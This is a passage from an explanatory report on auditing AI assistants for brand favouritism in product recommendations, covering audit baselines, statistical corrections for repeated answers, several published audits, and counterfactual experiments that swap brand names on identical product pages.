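|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 20% | Every seller deserves the same chance |
| Market share | 40% | Buyers' past choices should decide |
| Expert or test ratings | 30% | The best product should win, however narrowly |
| User's stated needs | 60% | The best match for each person should win |
| Equal rank at equal content | No share; the rank difference should be 0 | A name alone should earn nothing |

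The same answers give A three times its fair share by one standard and exactly its fair share by another.

**Equal exposure** depends on how many competitors the auditor counts. Schulte and colleagues' sports list has 43 names, which would entitle each to about 2 percent, and it mixes shoemakers with shops and a price-comparison site. Some audits also use equal exposure without naming it. Rienecker and colleagues avoided any external standard in their main analysis and compared regions through the ratio

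log((recommendations of US entities + 0.5) / (recommendations of European entities + 0.5))

where the added 0.5 prevents division by zero. They then tested whether the average differed from zero. Zero means that both regions appear equally often, so a well-informed reviewer would fail this test in any industry where most of the leading companies are American. The popularity slope has a similar limitation. An assistant that recommended brands exactly in proportion to their sales would have a positive slope, as long as brands that sell more also attract more searches.

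A **market-share** baseline depends on which market is chosen. Rienecker and colleagues also checked their results against real-world figures. Nine of the ten weekend destinations that GPT recommended most were in the US, and they contrasted this with a ranking of cities by international visitors, in which eight of the top ten were Asian. Few people fly to another continent for a weekend, so that ranking is a poor baseline. Their comparison for running shoes is better. Of the ten brands with the highest global sales, four were American, three European and three Asian, while the models recommended mostly American ones. However, counting the brands in a top ten doesn't measure their share of sales. A market-share baseline also rewards past advertising, and an assistant that matched it perfectly would never help a better newcomer.

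**Expert or test ratings** come closest to measuring quality, but experts disagree about what to test and how much each result should count. Following ratings can also turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in recommendations. If brand A scores 91 and brand B scores 90, an assistant that follows the test can put A first every time. Buyers lose nothing by this, but the company behind B may object that a one-point gap doesn't justify never coming first.

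**The user's stated needs** are the only baseline of the five that changes from person to person. Monaco and colleagues suggest comparing recommendations with an independent inventory of products matched for price and specification. For voting advice, the equivalent is to measure the distance between a voter's views and each party's positions. But people state few needs. The questions in Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' audit had a median length of eight words, and dozens of products may satisfy a request that short.

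**Equal rank at equal content** needs no market data, because the auditor compares the rank of the same page under two names. But a name can carry information that the page lacks, such as a company's record on repairs. A careful shopper might also prefer the familiar brand when two descriptions are identical. A rank difference therefore shows that the name affects the ranking, but not whether it should.

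### Is it biased to name the leading brands?

Monaco and colleagues call the preference for popular brands a bias, but they also give the best argument against that label. Established brands often have more consumer trust, better quality control and satisfied customers, so the average person may want them recommended. There is also more evidence about them, which makes recommending them less risky for the user than suggesting an unknown brand with six reviews.

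High mention rates for market leaders can also be less remarkable than they look. GPT named Samsung among its top five brands for 97 percent of Rienecker and colleagues' smartphone questions. They interpret rates like this as a sign of fixed preferences, but a human reviewer asked for five brands would probably also name Samsung nearly every time, because it is one of the world's largest phone makers.

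But fame reflects a company's age and advertising budget as well as its quality. If assistants recommend famous brands, those brands sell more and attract more reviews, which may end up in the next model's training data. A good new company has no obvious way into this loop. Rienecker and colleagues also report that the models' favourites persisted whether the question imitated a budget-conscious buyer or one who cared about the environment. Quality alone doesn't seem to explain recommendations that stay the same when users' needs change. However, large companies sell both cheap and expensive products, so this evidence is weaker for brands than it would be for individual products.

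Part of the disagreement is about who should be treated fairly. If ten brands are equally good, an assistant that always names the market leader does its users little harm, but the other nine brands are never recommended. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the assistant is biased, depending on whether they care about buyers or sellers. The factual part is easier to settle, because an auditor can compare brands with similar test scores and prices. If the famous ones still get more recommendations, measured quality doesn't explain their advantage.

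### A worked example: 60 answers out of 100

Suppose the auditor's 100 answers come from 10 prompts, each asked 10 times, and brand A is first in 60 of them. If every answer were independent of the others, the standard error, which measures how far the result typically strays from the true value by chance, would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 50 to 70 percent. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true share in about 95 of 100 repeated audits. The 40 percent market-share baseline and the 20 percent equal-exposure baseline both fall below the interval, so the auditor would conclude that the assistant favours A by either standard.

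But answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Imagine that A came first this many times on the ten prompts:

10, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 0

The first prompt might be about cameras, where A excels, and the last about the cheapest phone, which A doesn't make. Asking the camera question an eleventh time would add almost no information. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results for the same prompt are. It is 0 if the prompt makes no difference and 1 if each prompt always gets the same result. For these counts, it is about 0.5.

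Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error that adds a term for every pair of answers to the same prompt. If every prompt has m answers, the formula amounts to multiplying the variance, the square of the standard error, by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5

effective sample = 100 / 5.5 ≈ 18

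interval = 0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.24 / 18.2) ≈ 37% to 83%

The 100 answers carry only about as much information as 18 independent ones. The interval now includes 40 percent, so the auditor can no longer rule out that the assistant follows the market. It still excludes 20 percent, so A gets more than equal exposure. Corrections this large occur in practice. Miller found that the standard error tripled on one reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage.

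Even this interval is slightly too narrow, because the multiplier 1.96 is accurate only for many independent units and there are only ten prompts. A simple remedy is to average the answers to each prompt, treat the ten averages as the data, and use the multiplier for ten observations, 2.26. For the counts above, this gives an interval of about 33 to 87 percent, which does not change the conclusion about either baseline.

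Standard confidence intervals are less reliable when samples are small. In simulations reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), standard 95 percent intervals from 100 independent answers contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. With small samples of clustered answers, even intervals corrected for clustering contained it less often than they should. The paper recommends a Bayesian model that estimates the clustering along with the average. The standard formula fails most obviously when a brand appears in 10 answers out of 10, because it then gives 100 percent with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which the paper also recommends for independent answers, gives 72 to 100 percent.

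### Why the prompt is the unit

An auditor usually wants to know how an assistant answers the many questions people might ask, and the ten prompts are a sample of those. Chance enters when the auditor picks the prompts as well as when the assistant writes the answers. Resampling has to imitate both, which a method called the bootstrap can do:

1. Draw ten prompts at random from the ten, allowing repeats, so that some prompts appear twice and others not at all.
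2. Keep all the answers to each prompt drawn.
3. Recalculate the first-place share.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95 percent of the results.

Monaco and colleagues calculated most of their intervals this way. Resampling the 100 answers individually would reproduce the misleading 50 to 70 percent. Related prompts also need to stay together, so if an auditor asks one question on behalf of four imaginary customers, all four versions belong to the same unit. With only ten prompts, the bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow, as Bowyer and colleagues found for small samples, so it can't replace collecting more prompts.

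An exception is when an auditor cares only about ten particular questions, for example because a regulator has specified them. Those questions are not a sample from a larger set, so the only chance variation is between answers to the same prompt.

For the usual purpose, adding new prompts reduces error far more than repeating the same ones. In the worked example, even unlimited repeats would narrow the interval only from ±22.5 to ±21.5 points. Asking 100 different prompts once each would take as many queries as the original audit and narrow it to about ±10. Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per prompt per day, but their purpose is to estimate how visible a brand is on that particular prompt. Seven may be too few even for this, because if a brand appears in half the answers, the standard error is still 19 points.

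Results also vary from day to day. In one day's sample of about 200 Gemini answers about bird feeders, National Geographic's website received 3.2 percent of citations, and Sielinski's bootstrap interval was 2.4 to 4.2 percent. Its average share over nine days was 0.5 percent. Resampling one day's answers can't show how different the next day's will be, so an audit should spread its questions over several days or weeks.

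### Comparing two brands, or forty

Sielinski, who works for the company IQRush, also compared two websites' shares of citations in a sample of 200 queries about running gear. Tom's Guide had about 9.5 percent (interval 5.5 to 12.5) and Runner's World about 6.0 percent (interval 4.0 to 8.0). Because the intervals overlap, he concluded that the difference could be noise. That is reasonable here, but overlap is not a reliable test, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. An interval for the difference itself is a better test. If the two shares varied independently, it would run from roughly −0.5 to 7.5 points, which just includes zero.

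When two assistants answer the same prompts, the auditor should subtract one assistant's result from the other's on each prompt, then average the differences. Some prompts favour brand A on both assistants, and the subtraction removes this shared variation. If the two sets of results have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average difference is half what it would be if each assistant had answered a separate set of prompts.

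Testing many brands makes false alarms likely. If an assistant favours none of 40 brands and the auditor tests each at the usual 5 percent level, about two will look favoured or disfavoured by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 percent.

Two corrections are common, and both start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the assistant matched the baseline. If five brands have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.022, 0.045 and 0.3, the first four count as significant without correction.

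- Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, then 0.05/3, and stops at the first failure. The third brand's 0.022 exceeds 0.0167, so only two brands remain. This keeps the probability of even one false alarm below 5 percent.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares them with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, finds the last one that passes, and accepts it and everything before it. Three brands remain. This limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the brands the auditor reports.

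Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad search through hundreds of brands, where a few false alarms are tolerable. Holm is safer before accusing an assistant of favouring a particular company. The count of tests should include every assistant, market and measure the auditor tried, because reporting only the most striking combination raises the risk of false alarms again. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, can handle repeated answers to the same prompt and corrections for multiple tests.

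Corrections of this kind don't help if the auditor picks the brand with the highest share and then tests only that brand on the same data. The top brand in any sample probably ranks first partly by chance, so its measured share overstates its true share. The auditor can avoid this by using half of the prompts to pick the brand and the other half to measure its share.

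## Observation of deployed assistants answering shopping questions

In four recent audits, researchers sent deployed assistants large numbers of requests for recommendations and counted the names in the answers. They tested the assistants under ordinary conditions, or as close to them as an outsider could get, and did not alter any product, page or brand name.

| Audit | Date | Systems | Access | Size |
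|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rienecker and colleagues | Data from March 2025 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 | Fresh chat sessions | 2,070 questions |
| Jack and colleagues | Published May 2026 | Mainly GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | APIs | About 37,000 runs, 215 questions |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Data from September 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews | Websites and APIs | 1,536 answers, 117 questions |
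| Monaco and colleagues | Data from October 2026 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity Sonar | APIs | 19,200 answers, 80 questions |

Two of the teams include people who work outside universities. All four members of Jack and colleagues' team work at the marketing company Unusual, and their paper advises brands on where to spend their marketing budgets, so their employer benefits if brands worry about being invisible to AI. Four of the seven members of Rienecker and colleagues' team work at Stupid Human, the organisation that publishes their audit's questions and code, and the other three work at the University of Oxford.

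### Recommendations on the consumer websites

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took their questions from two public collections of conversations between real users and chatbots. A language model picked out possible requests for buying advice, and human annotators confirmed 2,528 of them. The researchers then chose 117 general questions about physical products from this set, leaving out any that were very specific or mentioned a place. The wording is therefore realistic, but the collections contain too many people interested in technology, so the products probably differ from those the average shopper asks about.

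The researchers put each question three times to ChatGPT's website, Gemini's website, both companies' APIs and Google Search. Of the 1,755 requests, 1,536 produced an answer. Nearly all the failures were Google searches, where they recovered an AI Overview in only 134 of 351 attempts. Whether an overview appears seems to depend on how the search is worded. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found one on 13.7 percent of trending US searches but on 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions.

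On the websites and in the overviews, 700 answers recommended at least one product or brand. The three systems presented their recommendations very differently.

| Share of these answers that | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| state a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| call a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| group products by category | 71% | 65% | 44% |

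A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers compared a sample of them with labels that three people had agreed on. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.78 for first-person preferences and 0.70 for "best". Labeling errors of that size can't explain the difference between 79 and 7 percent, but the difference between 43 and 48 percent means little.

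ChatGPT could write "my pick" about a different brand each time, so a first-person preference is not in itself favouritism. But such wording could make steering stronger if people follow a personal endorsement more readily than a list.

### The same question, asked again

ChatGPT often changed its picks when asked the same question again. The products in any two of its answers had an average Jaccard index of 0.18. For two lists of five products, that is an overlap of between one product, which gives 0.11, and two, which gives 0.25. The average was 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for Google's AI Overviews. ChatGPT's answers resembled each other about as much as they resembled those of AI Overviews.

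The form of the answer varied less. When questions were repeated, systems switched between naming a product and naming none for only 11 to 13 percent of them. They switched between calling something the best and not doing so for 27 to 40 percent, so one shopper may be told that one option is the best while another, asking the same question two hours later, sees a list of options.

Rienecker and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They ran their questions five times and ranked the laptop brands by how often each model recommended them across all 207 laptop questions in each run. For each of the three models, the rankings from any two runs had a correlation of at least 0.95, where 1 means an identical order.

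These results are compatible because one concerns single answers and the other concerns totals. GPT-4o included Dell among its top five in 85 percent of its laptop answers. If an assistant usually includes Dell and fills the other places from a long list of rivals, two answers can have little in common except Dell, while Dell's total barely changes. Counting brands instead of products also hides some variation, since two answers that recommend different Dell laptops count as agreeing. An individual shopper's answer is therefore hard to predict, but the share of shoppers who see a given brand may be very stable. That share is what matters for a company's sales, and an audit of favouritism has to estimate it.

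### The gap between a website and its API

Auditors like APIs because they can choose the model, fix its settings and switch web search on or off, none of which a consumer website reliably allows. But an API is a useful substitute for the website only if the two give similar answers.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to each assistant's website and API almost simultaneously, then compared the web domains displayed as sources. On average, the website and API shared 12.0 percent of these domains for ChatGPT and 14.8 percent for Gemini. They had no domain in common in 61 percent of the ChatGPT pairs of responses and 43 percent of the Gemini pairs.

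Some of that difference is ordinary variation. Two answers from ChatGPT's website to the same question shared only 26.0 percent of their domains, and two from its API shared 37.9 percent. But if the website and the API worked the same way, a mixed pair, with one answer from each, should overlap about as much as these matched pairs. Mixed pairs overlapped less than half as much. For Gemini, the overlap was 29.8 percent between website answers, 43.0 percent between API answers and 14.8 percent in mixed pairs. Changes on the web over time can't explain the lower overlap in mixed pairs, because their answers were collected a fraction of a second apart, while those in matched pairs were collected hours apart.

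The kinds of source also differed. ChatGPT's website more often displayed technology publishers such as TechRadar and Tom's Guide, whereas its API more often displayed manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely than its website to display YouTube, and 29 points more likely to display Reddit. An auditor who tested only ChatGPT's API might conclude that the assistant relies heavily on what companies write about themselves, but this is much less true of the website, which consumers use.

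The reason for the gap is unknown. Gemini's website showed which model it was using, and the researchers used the same one through the API. ChatGPT's website did not show this to logged-out users. When asked, ChatGPT named GPT-5.6 Luna, but a model's answer about itself is weak evidence. The companies may also use different hidden instructions or search settings on their websites than in their APIs.

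These percentages describe sources. The researchers did not compare the products that the websites and APIs recommended, which may differ less than the sources do because two review sites can praise the same phone. But Wang and colleagues found that Tesla appeared far less often in users' own accounts than through the API, so the names can also differ a great deal.

Monaco and colleagues and Jack and colleagues worked only through APIs, so if they report that a brand appears in 5 percent of answers, that figure may be wrong for the consumer app. A general tendency, such as naming popular brands more often, is more likely to hold in both, particularly if it appears in several companies' models. Neither audit checked whether such tendencies also appear on a consumer website.

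### Popular brands in the Italian market

Monaco and colleagues asked 20 questions in each of four sectors: insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport. They started from phrases that Italians type into Google and that contain no brand name, and a language model turned each phrase into a question, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. They asked every question on its own and after each of three short descriptions of a buyer, with and without web search, ten times, on three systems:

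80 questions × 4 versions × 2 search settings × 10 repeats × 3 systems = 19,200 answers

The researchers took the 1,176 brands that at least one system had named five or more times in a sector and sorted them into five equal groups by how often people search for them on Google. Brands in the least popular group appeared in fewer than 1 percent of answers, and those in the most popular group in 1.2 to 5.3 percent, depending on the system. The rates are low because each sector contains hundreds of brands and most questions concern only some of them. For example, treadmill makers are not relevant to a question about running shoes.

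More popular brands were mentioned more often in 23 of the 24 combinations of system, sector and search setting, after correction for multiple tests. The exception was Perplexity answering travel questions without web search. The strongest correlation was only 0.47, so plenty of well-known brands seldom appeared and some obscure ones appeared often.

Without web search, a brand with a hundred times as many Google searches as another appeared in fewer than two extra answers per 100. But the average brand appeared so rarely that this is a big relative advantage. When the systems could search the web, they named brands in the top fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand in the same sector.

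### With and without a web search

Monaco and colleagues found that the link between a brand's popularity and how often it was mentioned was almost the same with and without web search. A tenfold increase in a brand's Google searches was associated with 0.87 more mentions per 100 answers without web search and 0.89 more with it. They had expected a weaker link with search on, because fresh web pages might introduce smaller companies. Without search, a model can only name brands it learned about in training, which probably favours famous ones.

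The 95 percent interval for the difference was narrow, at −0.03 to 0.07. The researchers calculated it by resampling brands, not questions, so it does not reflect how the result might have differed with another 80 questions.

The overall tilt stayed the same with web search, but the slope rose in some markets and fell in others, changing which brands benefited. In insurance, search made the slope steeper on GPT, from 0.71 to 1.52, and on Perplexity, from 0.06 to 0.97. Perplexity almost never named an insurer without searching. The slope became flatter for travel on GPT and for sport on Perplexity.

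Gemini weakens the comparison further, because it searched for only 44 percent of the requests when search was on. More than half of its "search" answers therefore came from training alone. The answers for which it did search had a flatter slope, 0.95 compared with 1.34 when search was off. This might be because retrieval helps smaller brands, or because Gemini searches more often for questions where popularity matters less.

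One of two possible explanations for why searching made so little difference on average is that the model's existing knowledge shapes its searches. GPT's API lists its searches in order, and the model writes the first one before it has seen any web page. In travel, that first search already included 45 percent of the brands GPT mentioned from the most popular group, compared with 7 percent of those from the least popular group. In insurance the figures were 8 and 1 percent, and the other two sectors showed no significant difference. A search that contains the name of the tour operator Alpitour will mostly return pages about Alpitour, so a smaller rival is less likely to appear in the results.

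The other explanation is that web pages mostly cover popular brands. On GPT and Perplexity, more than 95 percent of the brands in the answers also appeared in at least one page the system had retrieved. Answers based on similar searches also named similar brands, which would be odd if the names came only from training. Both explanations may be true, and the audit can't measure how much each contributes. A name that appears in a retrieved page may have come from that page, or the model might have recommended the brand without it.

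### Brands that never appear

The Italian audit included a brand only after an assistant had named it, so it could not identify brands that the assistants never mentioned. Jack and colleagues instead began with a fixed list of 533 brands in 19 sectors and divided it into five levels of prominence. They took the two highest levels from rankings by the software review site G2 and the analyst firm Gartner. They drew most of the specialist brands from lists of start-ups, and the regional companies from national registers.

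The audit separates whether a brand "surfaces" from whether the assistant then recommends it. A brand surfaces if it appears anywhere in the assistant's searches or their results. The middle columns show rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, and the last column covers all of the roughly 37,000 runs.

| Level | Examples | Surfaces in a relevant query | Recommended once surfaced | Never surfaced |
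|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | Salesforce, HubSpot | 77% | 40% | 0% |
| Established challengers | Pipedrive, Trello | 60% | 47% | 0% |
| Mid-market | Copper, Sentry | 23% | 35% | 12% |
| Specialists | Logz.io, Wrike | 8% | 25% | 48% |
| Regional companies | Pennylane, BrightPay | 3% | 13% | 52% |

Multiplying the two rates suggests that Claude recommended a typical leader in about 31 percent of relevant answers and a typical regional company in 0.4 percent. Most of that gap arises during the search, where leaders surfaced roughly 25 times as often as regional companies. Once both had surfaced, Claude was only about three times as likely to recommend the leader. Among companies that surfaced, it recommended challengers more readily than leaders.

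The choice of search tool also matters more for small brands. Jack and colleagues replaced the assistants' own web search with two outside services, Exa and Brave. Among the brands that appeared at all, 60 percent of specialists did so only through these services, compared with 14 percent of leaders.

The researchers also ran 750 four-turn conversations in which Claude played the buyer and GPT-5.4 mini the adviser. Small brands came up about as rarely as they did after a single question, because the buyer mostly asked more about brands from the first answer. A human shopper might ask for lesser-known alternatives instead, but the researchers did not test this.

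The audit's baseline is weaker than its size suggests. Its list of relevant brands includes every brand in the question's sector, so it counts the French accounting company Pennylane as missing even when there is good reason to leave it out. The prominence levels are also partly circular, because the audit used G2 to help define the leaders and assistants draw some of their recommendations from G2. A brand that G2 ranks highly may therefore appear in answers because of its ranking and not because people know it. Finally, many of the brands sell business software, a market in which buyers rely heavily on such rankings, so the pattern may differ for consumer products such as shampoo.

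### American brands and the model's home country

Rienecker and colleagues built a test called ChoiceEval to check whether models favor companies from particular regions. For each of ten topics, GPT-4o wrote 23 questions for each of nine types of consumer, such as people on a budget or people who care about the environment. The researchers then asked all the questions in English from Sweden and compared how often each model's top five contained entities from the United States, Europe and Asia.

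Their results are in logarithms, which convert into ordinary ratios. This table gives the number of American recommendations for each Asian one.

| Topic | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel chains | 11.1 | 12.7 | 6.4 |
| Running shoes | 7.2 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| Electric cars | 2.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Laptops | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Smartphones | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Chinese model DeepSeek recommended American entities significantly more often than Asian ones in six of the eight topics in this comparison, with no significant difference in the other two. If models favoured companies from their own country, DeepSeek should have preferred Asian brands. For running shoes, it favoured American brands over Asian ones more strongly than GPT or Gemini did. The models differed most clearly on weekend destinations, where DeepSeek named European cities more often than American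 ones while GPT and Gemini did the reverse.

The evidence therefore supports a tilt toward the United States in all three models, often weaker in DeepSeek, rather than a general tendency for models to favour their home country. Because the test included only one Chinese model, that model's differences from the others could have many causes besides nationality. The "Asia" category also combines Chinese companies with Japanese and Korean ones, so it could hide a preference for Chinese brands.

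Some of the tilt may reflect guesses about where the user lives. When asked about telecommunication services, GPT named T-Mobile in 93 percent of its answers, and Gemini and DeepSeek named Verizon in 88 and 86 percent of theirs. The models may have treated users who write in English and mention no country as American. These suggestions are reasonable for someone in Ohio but poor for someone in Sweden. If a wrong guess about location is the cause, the remedy would be to find out where the user lives.

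The tilt also varies far more than the paper's discussion suggests. The discussion puts the ratio for the two American models near or above 7 to 1 in all comparisons, but in the paper's tables, GPT recommended about three American electric cars for every European one, and its smartphone recommendations lean toward Asia. GPT recommended about 140 American laptops for every European one, largely because Europe has few well-known laptop makers. These models are also old now, and no later audit in this group repeated the comparison.

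### What changes when the user says who they are

An audit that tells the assistant nothing about the user may exaggerate the advantage of famous brands, because the assistant has little reason to suggest anything unusual. Monaco and colleagues tested this with their three buyer descriptions, or personas. Each described the person's stage of life, experience and attitude to price in three sentences. One of the sport personas was a parent of young children who had recently taken up exercise and wanted to spend as little as possible.

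Without a persona, brands with ten times as many Google searches got 0.98 more mentions per 100 answers. This difference fell to 0.80 with the thrifty persona and to 0.85 when the researchers changed only the sentence about price. It was 0.89 in a third version, with a different stage of life or level of experience, but that decrease was not significant. Personas reduced the advantage of popular brands by up to about a fifth. One likely reason is that a budget gives the assistant something specific to search for. In three of the four sectors, the assistant's searches included a price word in 86 to 96 percent of cases with the two thrifty personas, compared with 25 to 46 percent without a persona.

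*Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026), from the same team at Unusual, tested whether the recommended brands change with the user's persona. The team put a sentence such as "I'm a…" before business and consumer questions, using ten personas that included an American founder without investors and a German finance manager. In 2,000 runs, the sets of recommended brands had a Jaccard index of 0.42 to 0.51 when the persona stayed the same and 0.22 to 0.35 when it changed. Changing the persona therefore altered the recommendations beyond the ordinary variation between repeats.

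Most of the changes in recommendations were among mid-market brands. When the persona changed, 20 to 29 percent of the recommended category leaders changed, compared with 39 to 75 percent of the mid-market brands. These figures overstate the effect of the persona, because the researchers did not subtract the changes that would occur if the same persona repeated the question. Recommendations of mid-market brands may vary more between answers even when the persona stays the same.

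This fits the results of Rienecker and colleagues, in which models put Tesla in the top five for about 90 percent of questions about electric cars, whichever type of consumer the question was written to imitate. A few leading brands seem to appear for nearly everyone, and the user's situation affects which others appear.

An assistant's answers can change between personas without being biased. If it mentions German accounting software to the German finance manager but not to the American founder, both have probably received better advice. The change becomes a problem when the persona's description has no bearing on the product, or when the assistant infers something false about the user.

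### Accounts that remember

All four audits used either APIs or sessions without any history, and a persona is a poor substitute for months of conversation. No published audit of shopping advice appears to have used logged-in accounts with memory, so there is little data on what assistants recommend to their regular users.

Such an audit is technically possible. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a privacy study, tested five commercial AI systems using accounts for invented users and different memory settings. The researchers used the systems' websites because the APIs lack long-term memory. They logged in and passed the bot checks by hand, then a script reused the login to open chats, send messages and record the replies. A shopping audit could do the same with two accounts that differ in one remembered fact, such as the user's income.

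The closest existing evidence is Wang and colleagues' study of real accounts. Two of its nine requests for recommendations, about credit cards and dating apps, were fairly close to shopping questions. On all nine, answers varied more in users' accounts than through the API. Like Tesla, the clothing company Patagonia appeared much less often in users' accounts, in 37 percent of answers compared with 91 percent through the API. But that question was about companies the user "might like", which invites a more personal answer than a request for a good vacuum cleaner does.

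The study also lost half of the people who began it, some because they did not want to log in to a chatbot account, so those who remained may differ from typical users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* explores another approach, in which users donate their ChatGPT data to researchers. Donated conversations would show what people saw when they asked for advice, but an auditor could not rerun them with one fact changed.

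More varied answers in personal accounts would not necessarily make assistants fairer to small brands. An assistant that remembers which brands a user owns might recommend them again, which would strengthen the market leaders. But it might also learn that a user prefers small manufacturers.

### From exposure to its cause

Two independent audits, covering models from four companies, found that assistants name well-known brands more often than obscure ones. Many small brands hardly appear at all. Whatever the reason, this matters to a company that is never mentioned, because shoppers can't follow a recommendation they don't receive.

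Recommendation counts do not show whether an assistant favors a brand because of its name. An assistant might recommend Technogym treadmills more often than a new competitor's because it knows the name from training or because the machines are better, and the counts would be the same either way. Turning off web search does not separate the two explanations, because the training data also contains reviews.

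In a second study, Monaco and colleagues used counterfactual queries, a more direct test that changes only the name on a product description.

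## Experiments that change only the name

If a model ranks the same product page differently under two names, and the difference is larger than the variation between repeated runs, the name must be the cause, because nothing else has changed. Researchers test employers in the same way, by sending them CVs that are identical except for the name.

The replacement name determines what the experiment measures, and Monaco and colleagues tested two kinds. Replacing a real name with an invented one tests for familiarity bias, the ranking advantage of a name familiar to the model over an unfamiliar one attached to the same content. Replacing a real name with a more famous one tests whether fame helps among brands already familiar to the model.

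### One page under five names

1. They took 24 questions from their audit of the Italian market, six from each of its four sectors.
2. For each question they collected five real product pages from the official sites of brands that assistants often named in reply. One page from the middle of a trial ranking became the target, and the other four never changed.
3. They replaced every name on the target page with a placeholder, including the names of the product and its technologies and the web address.
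4. They filled the placeholders in five ways, which they call signatures. The running-shoe page, for example, came from ASICS. It appeared with its true brand and product, as an ASICS shoe with an invented product name, and with that same invented product name under Nike, Mizuno and an invented brand, Kervino.
5. They prepared four versions of the text, the original and three rewrites that kept every fact.
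6. They gave the question and the five pages to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity Sonar and DeepSeek-V3.2, with web search off, and asked for a ranking of all five pages. They used ten balanced page orders, each twice.

24 questions × 5 signatures × 4 texts × 20 runs × 4 models = 38,400 rankings

Balancing the order was necessary because position alone affected the rankings. The target's average rank was 3.27 when it came first in the prompt and 3.54 when it came last. The confidence intervals are calculated with the 24 questions as the sample, not the 38,400 rankings.

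### Known names and famous names

The target page had an average rank of 3.21 under its true brand and product name and 3.65 under the invented brand, where 1 is best. The difference of 0.44 positions is equivalent to moving up one place in 44 of every 100 rankings. The page ranked better under its true name in all four sectors and with all four models, by between 0.24 positions on DeepSeek and 0.57 on GPT.

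| What the researchers compared | Positions gained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True brand and product, against invented brand and product | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.69 |
| True brand against invented brand, same invented product | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.51 |
| Less-known real brand against invented brand, same invented product | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Better-known against less-known real brand, same invented product | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.22 |
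| Rewritten text against original text | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.05 |

The 0.44 has three parts. Restoring the real product name accounts for 0.14. Another 0.11 is the difference between the true brand and a less-known brand that doesn't make the product, perhaps because the text doesn't fit the less-known brand. The remaining 0.19 is the difference between the less-known real brand and the invented one. This is the cleanest measure of familiarity bias, because both brand names are wrong for the page and the product name is the same.

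The better-known brand gained only 0.05 positions, which could easily be chance, even though it typically had more than 200 times as many Google searches as the less-known one. In 15 of the questions, the researchers could also pair each brand with one of its own real products, and they again found no difference between the brands.

A moderate effect of fame is still possible, because the interval reaches 0.22. Google searches are also an imperfect measure of a model's familiarity with a brand. By that measure, Renault was better known than Avis for car rental. In the 14 questions where the models themselves rated the more-searched brand as better known than the target, the gain was 0.15, still not significant. But if fame matters this little once the model has the pages, the popularity bias in live answers probably arises earlier, when the model recalls brands or searches for them.

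### Ten identical products

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) made the products identical too, writing lists of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One had a well-known name, such as CeraVe, and nine had invented names, such as HydraSync Therapy. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each had to recommend one product. The well-known brand won all 670 valid trials, although a random choice would have picked it about 67 times. The same happened with Anker for USB cables and Duracell for batteries.

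This result is compatible with the gain of 0.44 positions in the Italian experiment, although it looks far stronger. The five pages in that experiment described different products, which gave the models many other reasons to rank one above another. In Chu and Hou's lists only the names differed, so even a slight preference could decide every trial. The 100 percent result shows that the models consistently used the name to break ties, but it doesn't show that they gave the name much weight.

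To measure how much the brand name matters, Chu and Hou paired the well-known brand with one invented brand and gradually improved the invented brand's details. With equal specifications, the invented brand was chosen about 4 to 6 percent of the time. With a rating 0.1 star higher, it was chosen 64 percent of the time. By interpolation, it would be chosen half the time with a rating 0.075 star higher, a price 7.3 percent lower, or 1.6 times as many reviews.

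The models behind these averages differed widely. With the 0.1-star advantage, the invented brand won 92 percent of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 83 percent on Gemini but only 22 percent on Claude. Larger rating advantages raised its share on Claude to no more than about 43 percent, so a better rating alone never overcame the well-known brand's lead in most trials on that model.

The well-known brand was also the only real one on the list, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of fame from that of familiarity. Chu and Hou argue that the models weren't penalising unknown names, because overcoming such a penalty would have taken a large advantage. But a small penalty would be as easy to overcome as a small preference. Monaco and colleagues' results suggest that a less famous real brand would also have beaten the invented ones.

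### What a name tells the model

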